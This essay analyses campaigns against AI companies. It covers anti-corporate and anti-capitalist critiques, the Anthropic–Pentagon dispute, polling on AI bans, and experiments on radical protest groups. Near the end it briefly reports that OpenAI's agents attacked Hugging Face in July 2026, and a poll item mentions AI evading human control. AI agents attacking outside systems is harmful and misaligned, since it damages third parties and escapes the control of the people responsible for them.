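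The broadest charge is that the companies are deciding everyone's future without asking. In a 2022 survey that Lovely cites, nearly half of machine learning researchers gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Connor Leahy is chief executive of Conjecture, the start-up that ControlAI grew out of. He told Lovely that "completely unaccountable, unelected" technologists were willing to risk the lives of everyone's children.

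An obvious weakness of the consent argument is that the public didn't vote on the car or the smartphone either. Societies usually let companies build things first and write laws when problems appear. That makes sense when a later law can repair the harm, so the argument is only as strong as the claim that some of AI's harms would be irreversible.

Blaming companies has the advantage of uniting people who disagree about what AI can do. People who think chatbots are unreliable and overhyped can object to companies using them to judge job applicants, and people who expect superintelligence can object to the same companies trying to build it. Both groups want outsiders to control what the companies do.

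### AI Now's argument about concentrated power

The AI Now Institute makes the most developed anti-corporate case, which doesn't depend on AI becoming superhuman. The institute argues that a few firms' power over the public is harmful whether or not the technology works well.

AI Now's account begins around 2012, when researchers found that they could greatly improve existing methods by using more data and computing power. The largest technology firms already had both, so they hired the leading researchers and steered the field towards ever larger systems. New companies then had to rent computing power from these firms and reach customers through their products. When the US government sought to make Google sell its Chrome browser, OpenAI offered to buy it. AI Now takes this as a sign that even a famous start-up needs a large firm's products to reach the public.

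The AI Now Institute wants rules that ban the most harmful uses of AI outright, and regulators who do not rely on companies to evaluate themselves. It calls this a "zero trust" agenda. It would also break up large firms and change how venture capital funds new ones. It considers worker organising the clearest way to protect people, because workers can sometimes decide whether their employer uses AI at all. Amba Kak, one of its directors, says the institute's focus on government policy will fail unless people also build grassroots power, and that they will do so only if they see AI as affecting their own lives.

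Competition law has been a less reliable tool than AI Now hoped. In its report, AI Now celebrated court rulings that Google held illegal monopolies in search and advertising technology. But in September 2025 the judge in the search case declined to order the sale of Chrome, partly because AI chatbots had given Google new competition.

Campaigners who fear extinction have another reason to doubt that breaking up AI companies would help, because splitting one large company into three could create three competitors in the race. AI Now's answer is to reject the race for scale altogether, but a court in a monopoly case is unlikely to order that.

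The two camps also distrust each other's account of the danger. Sarah Myers West, AI Now's other director, told Lovely that talk of extinction was meant to "take all the air out of the room" and prevent action on present harms. Ajeya Cotra, who then studied AI risk at the foundation Open Philanthropy, found this baffling. She replied that if companies are building something that could kill everyone, the law should restrict them very stringently, so fear of extinction is "a very anti-industry belief to have".

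AI Now comes close to criticising capitalism itself. It says the AI industry's behaviour is typical of companies that put shareholders first, and that just listing firms leaves out some sources of their power. Yet it mostly directs its anger at "tech oligarchs", and its remedies would leave a market economy in place.

### The case against capitalism

Lovely argues that the leading AI companies show how little good intentions matter. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all began as independent organisations with a mission beyond profit, but they needed enormous sums to build their systems, which only large investors could supply. By early 2024, DeepMind belonged to Google, Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI, and Anthropic had taken up to $6 billion from Google and Amazon. A developer at one leading company told Lovely that its leaders wanted profit mainly to help raise money, but that investors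 then pressed them to seek it.

People inside these companies tried to resist. DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google in 2017 but stayed after Google raised their pay. OpenAI's non-profit board, which had a legal duty to humanity rather than to shareholders, fired Altman in November 2023. Microsoft offered jobs to all of OpenAI's employees, and the vast majority threatened to accept. Within a week, Altman was back and most of the directors who had fired him were gone. Lovely adds that the board acted mainly because it distrusted Altman, not because of an immediate safety concern. The episode is therefore better evidence of who controlled OpenAI than of investors overruling a safety decision.

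Competition adds to the pressure. When Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine, Google declared a "code red" and released its own chatbot, Bard, over the objections of staff. One employee had called Bard "a pathological liar". Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, doubts that intentions matter much under competition this intense.

A simplified example with invented figures shows why they might not. Two companies have each finished a new model, and each can release it now or spend six months testing it. The table gives one company's profit in billions of dollars.

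| | Rival tests | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | 5 | 1 |
| Company releases now | 8 | 3 |

Whatever its rival does, the company earns more by releasing now than by testing first. The rival faces the same figures, so both release and earn $3 billion each, although each would have earned $5 billion if both had tested. A more careful chief executive would face the same choice. If she tested anyway, her company would earn $1 billion while its rival earned $8 billion, and her investors might replace her.

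The example also shows that the anti-capitalist argument is incomplete. Suppose a law fined any company $4 billion for skipping the tests. Releasing now would earn a company $4 billion if its rival tested and lose it $1 billion if the rival didn't. Testing would be more profitable either way, and the companies would still be competing for profit. The race is a good reason to prefer binding rules to appeals to conscience, but it doesn't prove that capitalism has to end.

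An anti-capitalist can reply that companies will use their profits to stop such a law or to capture the officials who enforce it. A commenter on *Existential AI Safety needs an effective social movement* cites the Interstate Commerce Commission, which the United States created in 1887 to restrain the railways. The railways may have used it to suppress competition instead. This is a serious problem, but campaigners who blame companies worry about it too, and limits on lobbying would address part of it.

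Lovely's cover story concludes that the conflict is "capitalism versus humanity", but it discusses measures that do not require ending capitalism, including regulation, slower development and cooperation between the United States and China. He mainly wants socialists to take part in the debate, because legislators will otherwise listen only to technologists. According to its publisher, his book *Obsolete* sets out a plan for deciding AI's future democratically. So campaigners who blame capitalism can share near-term demands with those who blame companies.

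### What "safety" leaves out

The anti-capitalist diagnosis differs more from the usual case for AI safety on the subject of work. Even a perfectly controlled AI system would be controlled by somebody, most likely an employer. In *The Bosses' Oldest Dream*, another Jacobin article, Lovely argues that the designers of the first computers had worker discipline in mind and that today's AI industry is completing their project. On the radio programme This Is Hell! (*Can Humanity Survive AI?*), he said that if AI replaced most labour, the political question would be who received the extra wealth. OpenAI had promised to pass returns above 100 times an investment to its non-profit parent, but he pointed out that nothing forced it to share them with the world.

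Brian Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, thinks the word "safety" hides this question. *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (Chen, 2023), written just after President Biden signed an order on safe and trustworthy AI, warns that politicians would turn disputes about power into administrative tasks such as standards, audits and reports, while the constant surveillance and the decline of workers' power that make AI profitable continued. For example, a system that tracks warehouse workers could pass every safety test and still let their employer punish them for resting.

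Chen bases his warning on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's history of American policing. After the Second World War, President Truman's administration promised Black Americans safety from "lawless violence". Murakawa argues that this made police violence seem legitimate as long as officers followed procedure. Reformers began modernising the police, and the country's prisons later grew enormously.

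The analogy is suggestive, but it can't show that AI audits will have a similar effect. Chen agrees that AI should be safe, and a country can pass both a testing law and a law against tracking workers. His criticism applies more to demands for testing than to demands for a halt. A halt would stop companies from building more powerful systems, though employers could still use existing ones to watch people.

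### The Soviet objection

The Soviet Union is a counterexample to the idea that a country would be safer without capitalism. It had no capitalists, yet it built nuclear and biological weapons and spent heavily on rockets and military aircraft. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and in 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl. China is a more recent case, because its government sets many of the priorities of its AI industry and directs part of the investment.

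The main reply is that capitalism can be the main cause of the AI race even if it didn't cause every other dangerous technology. The leading AI developers in the United States are companies. A company that automates work keeps the savings, while the harm from unemployment or a catastrophe falls mostly on other people. A government would also gain from automation, but it would have to answer to the people who lost their jobs, so it has more reason to be careful. Even some defenders of capitalism agree that it speeds up AI, because the owners of computer hardware collect the returns, though they see this as an advantage.

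This reply is persuasive about jobs but less so about weapons, because governments want military power at least as much as companies want profit. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance at home or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of the company's technology. Dario Amodei said that his company could not "in good conscience" agree, according to *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026). The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk.

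Public ownership might therefore end the race between companies without slowing the race between countries. A treaty could slow both, whoever owned the developers. PauseAI's *The Anthropic saga exposes AI's regulatory black hole* concluded from the Pentagon dispute that neither corporations nor governments can be trusted. The Soviet example is strong evidence against the idea that ending capitalism would be enough to stop the race, though it doesn't refute the claim that capitalism makes the race faster.

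### Whether any AI company is an ally

A campaign against one AI company can advertise another. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after a dispute about safety, and the company has worked hard to present itself as the most ethical in the industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Cost of Conscience*. A customer who is angry with OpenAI may switch to Anthropic's Claude. Felix's *Is any AI safe from your boycott?*, an article in a London student newspaper, discussed this problem after the Pentagon dispute and referred to Anthropic's "convenient conscience".

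Anthropic's record gives critics of capitalism some of their best evidence. In 2023 the company promised never to train a model unless adequate safety measures were already in place. The Next Web reports that Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026 and now commits only to matching its competitors' safety efforts. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the new policy, quoted by andreisavine in *Anthropic's Last Brake Disconnects*, the company argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Lovely makes a similar argument, but Anthropic offers it as a reason to keep building.

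But the same company gave up military business days later because it would not accept the Pentagon's terms. Competition did not force that decision. Leaders seem to find it easier to refuse particular uses of their product than to stop making it.

Anti-corporate campaigners can avoid the problem by naming the whole industry instead of its worst member. PauseAI says the lesson of the Pentagon dispute is not to trust Anthropic. This approach is difficult because many people who worry about AI do trust Anthropic, at least more than its rivals. Careers advisers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can and has funded much AI safety work, have continued to recommend jobs there.

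The argument for treating Anthropic as an ally is that somebody will build advanced AI, so it's better if careful people are among those building it. They can do safety research on the newest models, and politicians may believe a warning from the industry. The argument against is that these people lend the company their reputations, gain a financial interest in its success, and become harder for their friends to criticise.

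This dispute has become personal. Joe Carlsmith, who had worked for Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), announced in November 2025 that he was joining Anthropic. He wrote that the technology being built by companies like Anthropic had a significant probability of destroying humanity's entire future. According to *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry*, Holly Elmore publicly responded with one word, "Sellout." In *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, she accuses effective altruists of lacking courage and says she sees fear in their eyes when they consider opposing AI companies or losing the "legitimacy" that comes from being associated with them.

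Elmore's approach has also divided the campaigners who want a pause. PauseAI has withdrawn its endorsement of PauseAI US. In the discussion under *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, one commenter summarises her defence of angry call-outs: the situation is an emergency, people ignore polite criticism, a confrontation can begin to change someone's mind, and call-outs bring in donations and recruits. The commenter was not convinced. Even if call-outs bring in recruits, they could also alienate insiders who might otherwise have spoken up or resigned.

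### Criticism of companies from the right

Conservatives attack technology companies too. In August 2025 the Republican senator Josh Hawley began investigating Meta after Reuters reported that its internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. He asked whether there was anything large technology companies would not do for money. Steve Bannon, alongside Bernie Sanders, endorsed the declaration on AI policy, which demands that AI companies be accountable.

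Donald Trump attacked the AI company Anthropic for a very different reason, which was that it had imposed too many limits on its technology. During the Pentagon dispute in February 2026, he called its leaders "Leftwing nut jobs" and accused them of putting American lives in danger, according to Q Radio's *Trump's furious response to Anthropic is as much about power*. Campaigners who want stricter safety rules could not count on his anger as support.

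None of these men blamed capitalism. Hawley came closest when he complained about greed, but he meant the greed of particular firms. Free-market writers on the right defend capitalism when others blame it. When the critic Evgeny Morozov wrote in the New York Times that AGI would strengthen neoliberalism, the creed of free markets and small government, Econlib's *Neoliberalism on Trial* answered him. Some conservatives distrust markets, and a few may well blame them for AI, but the prominent attacks are on companies.

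Writers on the left use both kinds of language. Jacobin's *Critics of AI Aren’t Anti-Tech Extremists*, which defends people protesting against data centres in 2026, begins with "the barons of Big Tech" and lists the concentration of corporate power among the protesters' concerns. A conservative who objected to a data centre near his home could agree with much of that, even though Jacobin is a socialist magazine.

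## Whether radical demands and radical groups cost support

Moderates predict that a demand to stop AI will put people off and damage the whole cause's reputation, while advocates of a halt predict that it will make smaller demands look reasonable. Pollsters have tested the AI demands on the public, but almost all the evidence about radical groups comes from other causes, mainly climate change and animal rights.

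### Rules, a pause and a ban in the polls

The closest comparison comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). In June 2026 the institute, which polls Americans on AI, offered 1,007 likely voters pairs of policies for the most advanced systems and asked them to choose one from each pair. It used three policies:

- Mandatory standards, under which companies would have to build in safeguards that stop AI from evading human control and stop people from using it to make bioweapons.
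- A ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe.
- No regulation, with users responsible for anything illegal they do with AI.

Voters preferred standards to a ban by 66% to 21%. When the alternative was no regulation, support for a ban tripled to 63%, with 17% preferring no regulation. The institute concludes that voters were rejecting an unregulated industry more than they were calling for a ban.

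Two questions about data centres show the same pattern, and here the ban was worded identically in both. When the alternative was a local data centre with no AI rules, 57% chose the ban, compared with only 38% when the data centre's AI had to meet rules on safety, security and transparency.

The choice between standards and a ban was slightly uneven, though, because the standards option came with a promise of safeguards against loss of control. A voter who believed that promise had little reason to want a ban. Campaigners for a halt say nobody yet knows how to provide such safeguards.

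In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, a condition that could mean a ban lasting many years. Yet 66% preferred standards to a ban. If everyone answered both questions, at least 48% of voters held both views, because the two shares add up to 148%. These voters may see standards as the way to enforce the condition. Or they may have agreed with a sensible-sounding statement without thinking about what it would require, as people often do in surveys.

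Strict demands also do well when pollsters present them alone. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). In a Data for Progress poll of more than 1,300 likely voters, 68% supported the proposal and 25% opposed it, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. Support ranged from 63% of Republicans to 72% of Democrats. The question combined the ban with the pause, so the result can't show which of them people liked.

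The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, also found support for both rules and a pause. In its survey of US adults, 73% favoured slow, heavily regulated development and 64% favoured an "immediate pause" until the technology is proven safe.

A broader ban did much worse in a poll by the Searchlight Institute, a Democratic think tank. According to a news report reposted by the blog The Greek Courier (2026), Americans preferred regulating AI to banning further research by 62% to 18%. When the choice was between a ban and unregulated development, 30% chose a ban and 34% chose no regulation.

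| Strict demand | Alternative offered | Chose or supported the demand | Chose the alternative or opposed the demand | Pollster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on more powerful systems until proven safe | Mandatory standards | 21% | 66% | AI Policy Institute |
| Ban on more powerful systems until proven safe | No regulation | 63% | 17% | AI Policy Institute |
| Ban on further AI research | Regulation | 18% | 62% | Searchlight Institute |
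| Ban on AI | Unregulated development | 30% | 34% | Searchlight Institute |
| Permanent ban on superintelligence, plus a pause on advanced AI until rules exist | None | 68% | 25% | Data for Progress |
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show control | None | 82% | 8% | AI Policy Institute |

Support for a strict demand therefore ranges from 18% to 82%, and most of that range seems to come from how pollsters put the question. Changing only the alternative offered to respondents moved support for a ban by 42 points within one survey. The content of the ban matters too. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% supported the AI Policy Institute's ban, which was temporary and left existing systems alone, while 30% supported Searchlight's outright ban. The two polls were about half a year apart, but worry about AI had risen by only seven points in the two years to December 2025, according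 to Fox News, so a change in public opinion is unlikely to explain the 33-point gap.

In both surveys that let people choose between rules and a ban, about two-thirds chose rules and about a fifth chose a ban. Other polls fit this preference. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Gallup found that 80% of US adults would keep rules on safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% would put speed first. People agree more widely on the aim than on any method. About eight in ten adults told the Associated Press and NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

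A campaign for a ban could therefore have majority support as long as voters hear about no other bill. Opponents could take away much of that support by offering a testing law, without attacking the ban. The ban's advocates could argue that the testing law would fail, but none of these polls measures how many people that argument would win back.

### The slogan "defund the police"

After a police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis in 2020, many American campaigners against police violence adopted the slogan "defund the police". In an ABC News/Ipsos poll that June, 34% of Americans supported the movement to defund the police and 64% opposed it.

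The same poll also described the policy without the slogan, as cutting the local police budget, even if that meant fewer officers, and spending the money on mental health, housing and education. Support rose only to 39%. The slogan may have lowered support by about five points, but 60% opposed the policy even without it.

A milder policy did far better in a Reuters and Ipsos poll that month, with 76% supporting moving some police money into officer training and local programmes for homelessness, mental health and domestic violence. This version didn't mention fewer officers, and training would keep part of the money within the police. The comparison suggests that AI campaigners could gain more support by changing what a ban does than by giving it a gentler name, which would gain them little. For example, they could state what would end the ban.

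### Contrast and contamination

A radical group can also raise or lower support for groups that make milder demands or use milder tactics. Social scientists call this the radical flank effect.

Radical activists may increase support for moderate groups in the same movement through contrast. Someone who has just read about activists throwing stones may find a group that lobbies politicians reasonable by comparison, see its members as more like her, and so support it more. The stone-throwing may instead make her think worse of everyone in the movement, including the moderates, which psychologists call assimilation.

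In an early historical study, the sociologist Herbert Haines found that outside donations to moderate American civil rights groups grew in the 1960s as more radical Black groups became prominent. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, explain that such cases are hard to interpret because a group may turn to extreme tactics when a moderate rival is already winning support and attention. The moderates' success would then have caused the radicalism rather than resulted from it.

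### Experiments that separate demands from tactics

Most radical groups have both radical demands and radical tactics, so earlier studies could not separate their effects. Simpson and colleagues did so in two online experiments with a total of 2,772 people. Each participant read about one activist group and then about a second, moderate group, whose description never changed. The researchers randomly varied whether the first group had radical or moderate demands, and separately whether it used radical or moderate tactics.

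In the first experiment, on animal rights, the moderate demand was better conditions on factory farms, and the radical one was an end to all human use of animals for food. Activists with moderate tactics marched and taught, while those with radical tactics blocked offices, threw blood and entrails in the street, and in some cases advocated violence. In the second experiment, on climate change, the moderate demand was to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years, and the radical one was to end all fossil fuel use within one year. The radical activists damaged company property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

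The table shows average support for the unchanging moderate group. The two experiments used different scales, so the columns can't be compared with each other.

| What participants had read about the first group | Animal rights | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate demand, moderate tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Radical demand, moderate tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Moderate demand, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
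| Radical demand, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics raised support for the moderate group in both experiments, and in the climate experiment they also made people say they were more willing to attend its events or sign its petitions. Radical demands had no statistically detectable effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment. PauseAI is closest to the radical-demands condition, because it combines a large demand with lawful protest. These results give little support to the idea that its demand makes moderates look better, and no support to the fear that it makes them look worse.

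The benefit from radical tactics was small. The published figures imply a Cohen's d of about 0.14 in both experiments. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If you randomly picked one person who had read about radical tactics and one who had not, the first would support the moderate group more about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if reading about the tactics had no effect.

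The radical group itself lost far more support. In the animal rights experiment, average support for the first group fell from 4.46 to 2.53 when its demand was radical, a d of about 1.1. Radical tactics reduced its support from 3.94 to 2.99, a d of about 0.5. A group could therefore lose more support for its demands than for its tactics. Demanding a temporary AI ban would probably lose a group less support than the radical demand did in this experiment, though nobody can say how much less. Ending all use of animals for food would change what most people eat every day, whereas a halt to training new AI models would leave them with the products they already use. A temporary AI ban can also win a majority in polls.

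Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design favoured contrast, because participants read about the two groups one after the other. Someone who hears about them months apart may mix them up. The moderate group's support could also fall if opponents persuaded the public that the two were the same group.

*The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) tested the effects of radical tactics but not demands. Participants read an invented newspaper article about two environmental groups. In the two versions relevant here, the main group was always peaceful, while the smaller group was peaceful in one and violent in the other. The study measured support as willingness to join a group's protests, donate to it or share its posts, which is closer to mobilisation than to agreement.

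The two studies had different results. In the first, 485 British participants read about a dispute over university catering. Support for the peaceful group rose from 3.36 to 4.12 on a seven-point scale when the other group was violent (d = 0.50). In the second, 455 Americans read about a campaign against fracking. Support for the peaceful group rose only from 3.56 to 3.83, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

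In the American study, the violent group was the one affected. Its support was 2.70 when the main group was also violent and only 1.91 when the main group was peaceful, although the article described its actions in the same words both times. Contrast can thus hurt radicals without helping moderates. The peaceful group did gain support among people sympathetic to environmental causes and not among others, but the difference between the two sets of people was not statistically significant.

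The large British result has since failed to replicate. Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, repeated the catering study with 127 Americans and found almost no difference in support for the peaceful group (d = 0.03). The sample was smaller than the original and politically different. With so few participants, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from roughly -0.3 to 0.4, which casts doubt on the original 0.50 but is compatible with the 0.14 in the earlier experiments. A study would need about 1,600 participants to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.14. A disruptive group most likely helps moderates slightly or not at all, and none of these experiments found that it harmed them.

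### The activist's dilemma

A disruptive group's tactics can also affect support for the group itself and for its cause. In *The Activist's Dilemma*, published in 2020, Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff ran six experiments on movements that included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. Participants read about either moderate protest or extreme protest, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. Extreme protest reduced support for the movement in all six experiments and for its central cause in five of them.

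Extreme protest gets attention, which a small movement badly needs, but loses support among the people who notice it. Two of the same researchers worked on the radical flank experiments, which found no loss of support for the broader aims of the animal rights or climate movements. One possible reason for the difference is that participants in those experiments also read about a moderate group, so they had another way to support the cause.

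Extinction Rebellion, a British climate group, shows how much attention disruption can bring. In April 2019 it blocked five central London road junctions for ten days. Police made more than 1,000 arrests, and the organisers claimed tens of thousands of participants. *Large-Scale Disruptive Activism Strengthened Environmental Attitudes in the United Kingdom* (Kenward and Brick, 2024) followed a nationally representative sample of 832 people, 442 of whom remained in the study after the protests. The share who had heard of Extinction Rebellion rose from 9% to 50%.

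Public concern about the environment rose slightly over the same period and did not become more polarised. In separate polling, the share of people who named the environment among the country's three most important issues rose more, from about 17% to about 27%. School strikes and a David Attenborough documentary may have contributed, but the jump came at the time of the blockades.

On average, people were no more willing to protest or campaign than before, but they had become more divided about it, as they had about the disruption. An experiment that Kenward and Brick ran on 1,441 people during the first two days helps to explain the division. A video by the activists raised support for disruption considerably and willingness to take action slightly. A BBC clip raised support for disruption a little, while a Daily Mail article had no effect on it but slightly reduced willingness to take action.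 Extinction Rebellion collected the data and Kenward took part in the protests, but the data are public and the researchers registered most of their analysis in advance.

The best-known test of the radical flank effect outside the laboratory examined a later British campaign. In November 2022 Just Stop Oil, which wanted no new oil and gas projects, disrupted the M25 motorway around London for several days. In a study published in 2024, Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people before and after the disruption. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a long-established moderate group, and to support it more.

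This fits the contrast explanation, but the researchers did not control who heard about the protests. Growing interest in climate change that month might have led someone both to learn about Just Stop Oil and to warm to Friends of the Earth. The study is also not a fully independent check on the 2022 experiments, because Brent Simpson, who led them, co-wrote it with members of Social Change Lab.

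Insulate Britain combined disruptive tactics with a modest demand. In autumn 2021 its members repeatedly blocked the M25 to demand that the government insulate homes, and police made hundreds of arrests. Few people object to insulation, yet polls that autumn found most Britons opposed the group's actions. A modest demand doesn't make disruptive tactics popular, so asking only for safety testing would not make an AI group's blockade popular.

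### Groups that few people have heard of

The contrast effect requires an audience that knows about both groups. Experimenters can ensure this by describing both groups to participants, but campaigners can't. Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth were both widely known in Britain by the end of 2022. AI protests have been tiny by comparison, and few people can probably tell PauseAI from Stop AI.

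In the climate experiment, radical tactics raised support for the moderate group by 3.8 points. If 5% of the public know of both a disruptive AI group and a moderate one, and the effect on them is the same, average support for the moderate group across the whole public would rise by about 0.2 points, which no ordinary poll could detect.

People who have heard of only one AI group are more like the participants in *The Activist's Dilemma*, who read about a single set of protesters. If the group they know is the one that blocks doors, it may lose their support without sending them to a moderate alternative. This is close to Leicht's fear that the public will know AI safety only through its loudest protesters. However, a group that hardly anyone has heard of can't put many people off.

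Legislators, journalists and employees of AI companies are more likely than the wider public to know several of the groups, so contrast could affect them even if it has no effect on the public. They also have more influence over policy. But the experiments sampled the general public, and a legislator's staff may judge a group by its expertise or the voters it represents rather than by whether they identify with it.

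Extinction Rebellion was almost as obscure in early April 2019 as AI protest groups are now, so obscurity need not last. The group became known by mobilising thousands of people to block roads, many of them willing to be arrested. Stop AI has used similar tactics with a handful of people. Extinction Rebellion's fame probably came from the size of its blockades and from the public's existing awareness of climate change, both of which are harder to copy than the tactic.

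### Violence and threats

The threats against OpenAI in November 2025 and the petrol bomb attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026 have linked AI protest with violence. Stop AI denounced the man behind the threats, and PauseAI condemned the attack.

In the closest experiment, an American study by Dasch and colleagues, participants read an article about two groups that had split over tactics, much as Stop AI's founders broke with PauseAI over illegal action. The violent group vandalised the mayor's house and destroyed a fracking company's property, but the peaceful group lost no support.

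But the attack on Altman's home differed from that experiment because nobody has suggested that a group planned it, and the suspect's reported link was to PauseAI, the law-abiding group. Contrast can help PauseAI only if people see the violence as separate from it. The OpenAI executive who blamed the rhetoric of "doomers" made that harder, because the word covers everyone who warns about AI, from people who throw petrol bombs to researchers who ask for testing. A quick condemnation helps to make that separation clear, but it may reach fewer people than news of the attack.

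Studies of real violence give more cause for concern than the experiments do. Dasch and colleagues review several. During the American civil rights era, violent protests shifted public debate from civil rights towards social control and moved white voters towards the Republicans. An unexpected riot in Barcelona reduced support for the movement against austerity. Green parties won fewer votes where environmental sabotage had occurred nearby. But a mix of peaceful and violent Black Lives Matter protests in 2020 predicted more support for the protesters' policies among conservatives living nearby. Most of these studies measured votes or support for a whole cause, where a radical group's bad reputation would do the most harm if it spread, while the experiments mainly measured support for a particular group.

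The political setting may affect how people judge illegal protest. Research that Kenward and Brick cite suggests the public objects more to extreme protest when a cause seems to be making progress through ordinary politics. People could reasonably disagree about whether campaigns on AI risk are making such progress. A bill to ban superintelligence and a voluntary White House accord both appeared in September 2026, but the president refused to slow development.

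None of the polls described here can isolate the effect of either AI incident, because none asked the same people about the groups before and after. The available figures show only that support for strict limits did not collapse. The Future of Life Institute found 64% in favour of a pause in October 2025, before both incidents, and Data for Progress found 68% in favour of a pause combined with a ban in September 2026, after both, though the questions and samples differed. Between the two polls, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which could have raised support for a pause by more than the violence reduced it.

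## How the public sees technology firms compared with other industries

Campaigners who blame AI companies often borrow from earlier campaigns against oil, tobacco and seed companies. Oil was an easy target, because for years Americans rated it below almost every other industry. Technology has been much more popular, but its ratings depend heavily on what pollsters ask about. Americans like the computer industry, have little confidence in large technology companies, and trust the people who run them even less than they trust other business leaders.

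### Industry ratings since 2012

Every August since 2001, Gallup has asked Americans how positively or negatively they view each of about 25 business sectors. *Farming, Computer, Restaurant Industries Lead U.S. Ratings* gives the results for August 2025. Farming came first, with 60% positive, followed by the computer industry with 59%. Restaurants, at 52%, were the only other sector that most people viewed positively. About six in ten viewed the federal government and the pharmaceutical industry negatively, and 51% viewed healthcare negatively. The other 19 sectors, which include banking, oil and gas, and the internet industry, had positive ratings between 29% and 43%.

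Pollsters often compare industries by net rating, the share of people with a positive view minus the share with a negative one. In 2012, Gallup found that 73% viewed the computer industry positively and 10% negatively, a net rating of +63. For oil and gas, the shares were 22% and 61%, a net rating of −39.

Industries with similar positive ratings can have very different net ratings. In one edition of the survey, Gallup found that about a third of Americans viewed the pharmaceutical industry positively, and about a third viewed advertising and public relations positively. But far more people disliked the drug companies, so their net rating was −23, compared with +3 for advertising and public relations. Net ratings don't distinguish mild dislike from strong dislike. Of the 51% who disliked healthcare in 2025, nearly half were "very negative", according to Health Populi's *The least positively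 viewed industries in America* (2025).

| Sector | Year | Positive | Negative | Net rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 2012 | 73% | 10% | +63 |
| Oil and gas | 2012 | 22% | 61% | −39 |
| Restaurants | 2016 | 66% | 7% | +59 |
| Computers | 2016 | 66% | 13% | +53 |
| Computers | 2025 | 59% | At most 41% | At least +18 |
| Healthcare | 2025 | At most 49% | 51% | At most −2 |
| Pharmaceuticals | 2025 | At most about 40% | About 60% | At most about −20 |

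The limits for 2025 come from assuming that nobody was neutral, which is the worst case for the computer industry and the best case for the other two. Even then, the computer industry would be nearly 40 points ahead of pharmaceuticals. The true gap was probably larger, because there are always some people who are neutral.

The computer industry's popularity has fallen over the long run, but not steadily. In 2016 Gallup found that 66% viewed it positively, the same share as for restaurants. By 2022 only restaurants and farming had majority approval, according to The Washington Times' *Gallup poll*, so the computer industry must have been at 50% or lower. Ratings of computers and the internet had fallen more than those of any other sector since 2017, mostly before the pandemic. The computer industry's rating then rose at least nine points by 2025.

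During those three years, ChatGPT and its rivals spread and American voters became more worried about AI. If people had AI in mind when they rated the computer industry, its rating should have fallen. They were probably thinking of laptops and phones instead. Part of the longer decline also has little to do with technology, since the average positive rating across all sectors fell from 49% in 2017 to 38% in 2025.

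Opinion of the oil and gas industry moved the other way. It was usually the lowest-rated sector before 2014, and Gallup noted that it did better in later years when petrol was cheaper. In 2022, 62% of Americans viewed it negatively, but its positive rating rose by eight points between 2024 and 2025. The computer industry's positive rating was 51 points higher than oil's in 2012 and between 16 and 30 points higher in 2025. Prices probably explain part of oil's recovery, so an industry's image can improve while campaigners are still attacking it.

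### Confidence in the companies and their leaders

The public rates large technology companies much lower than the computer industry. Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* (2026) reports that only 20% of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in these companies in June 2026, down from 32% in 2020. The share with very little or none rose from 32% to 41% in one year, and no other institution in the survey had a similar increase.

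Gallup (2026) published the full results separately, and they allow a comparison with banks and the medical system. The last column is the share with a great deal or quite a lot of confidence minus the share with very little or none.

| Institution, June 2026 | Great deal or quite a lot | Some | Very little or none | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | 28% | 44% | 27% | +1 |
| Medical system | 28% | 39% | 33% | −5 |
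| Large technology companies | 20% | 38% | 41% | −21 |
| Big business | 17% | 34% | 48% | −31 |

This order reverses the industry ratings, in which computers scored higher than both banking and healthcare. People can be glad to own a computer and still doubt that Google or Meta behaves well.

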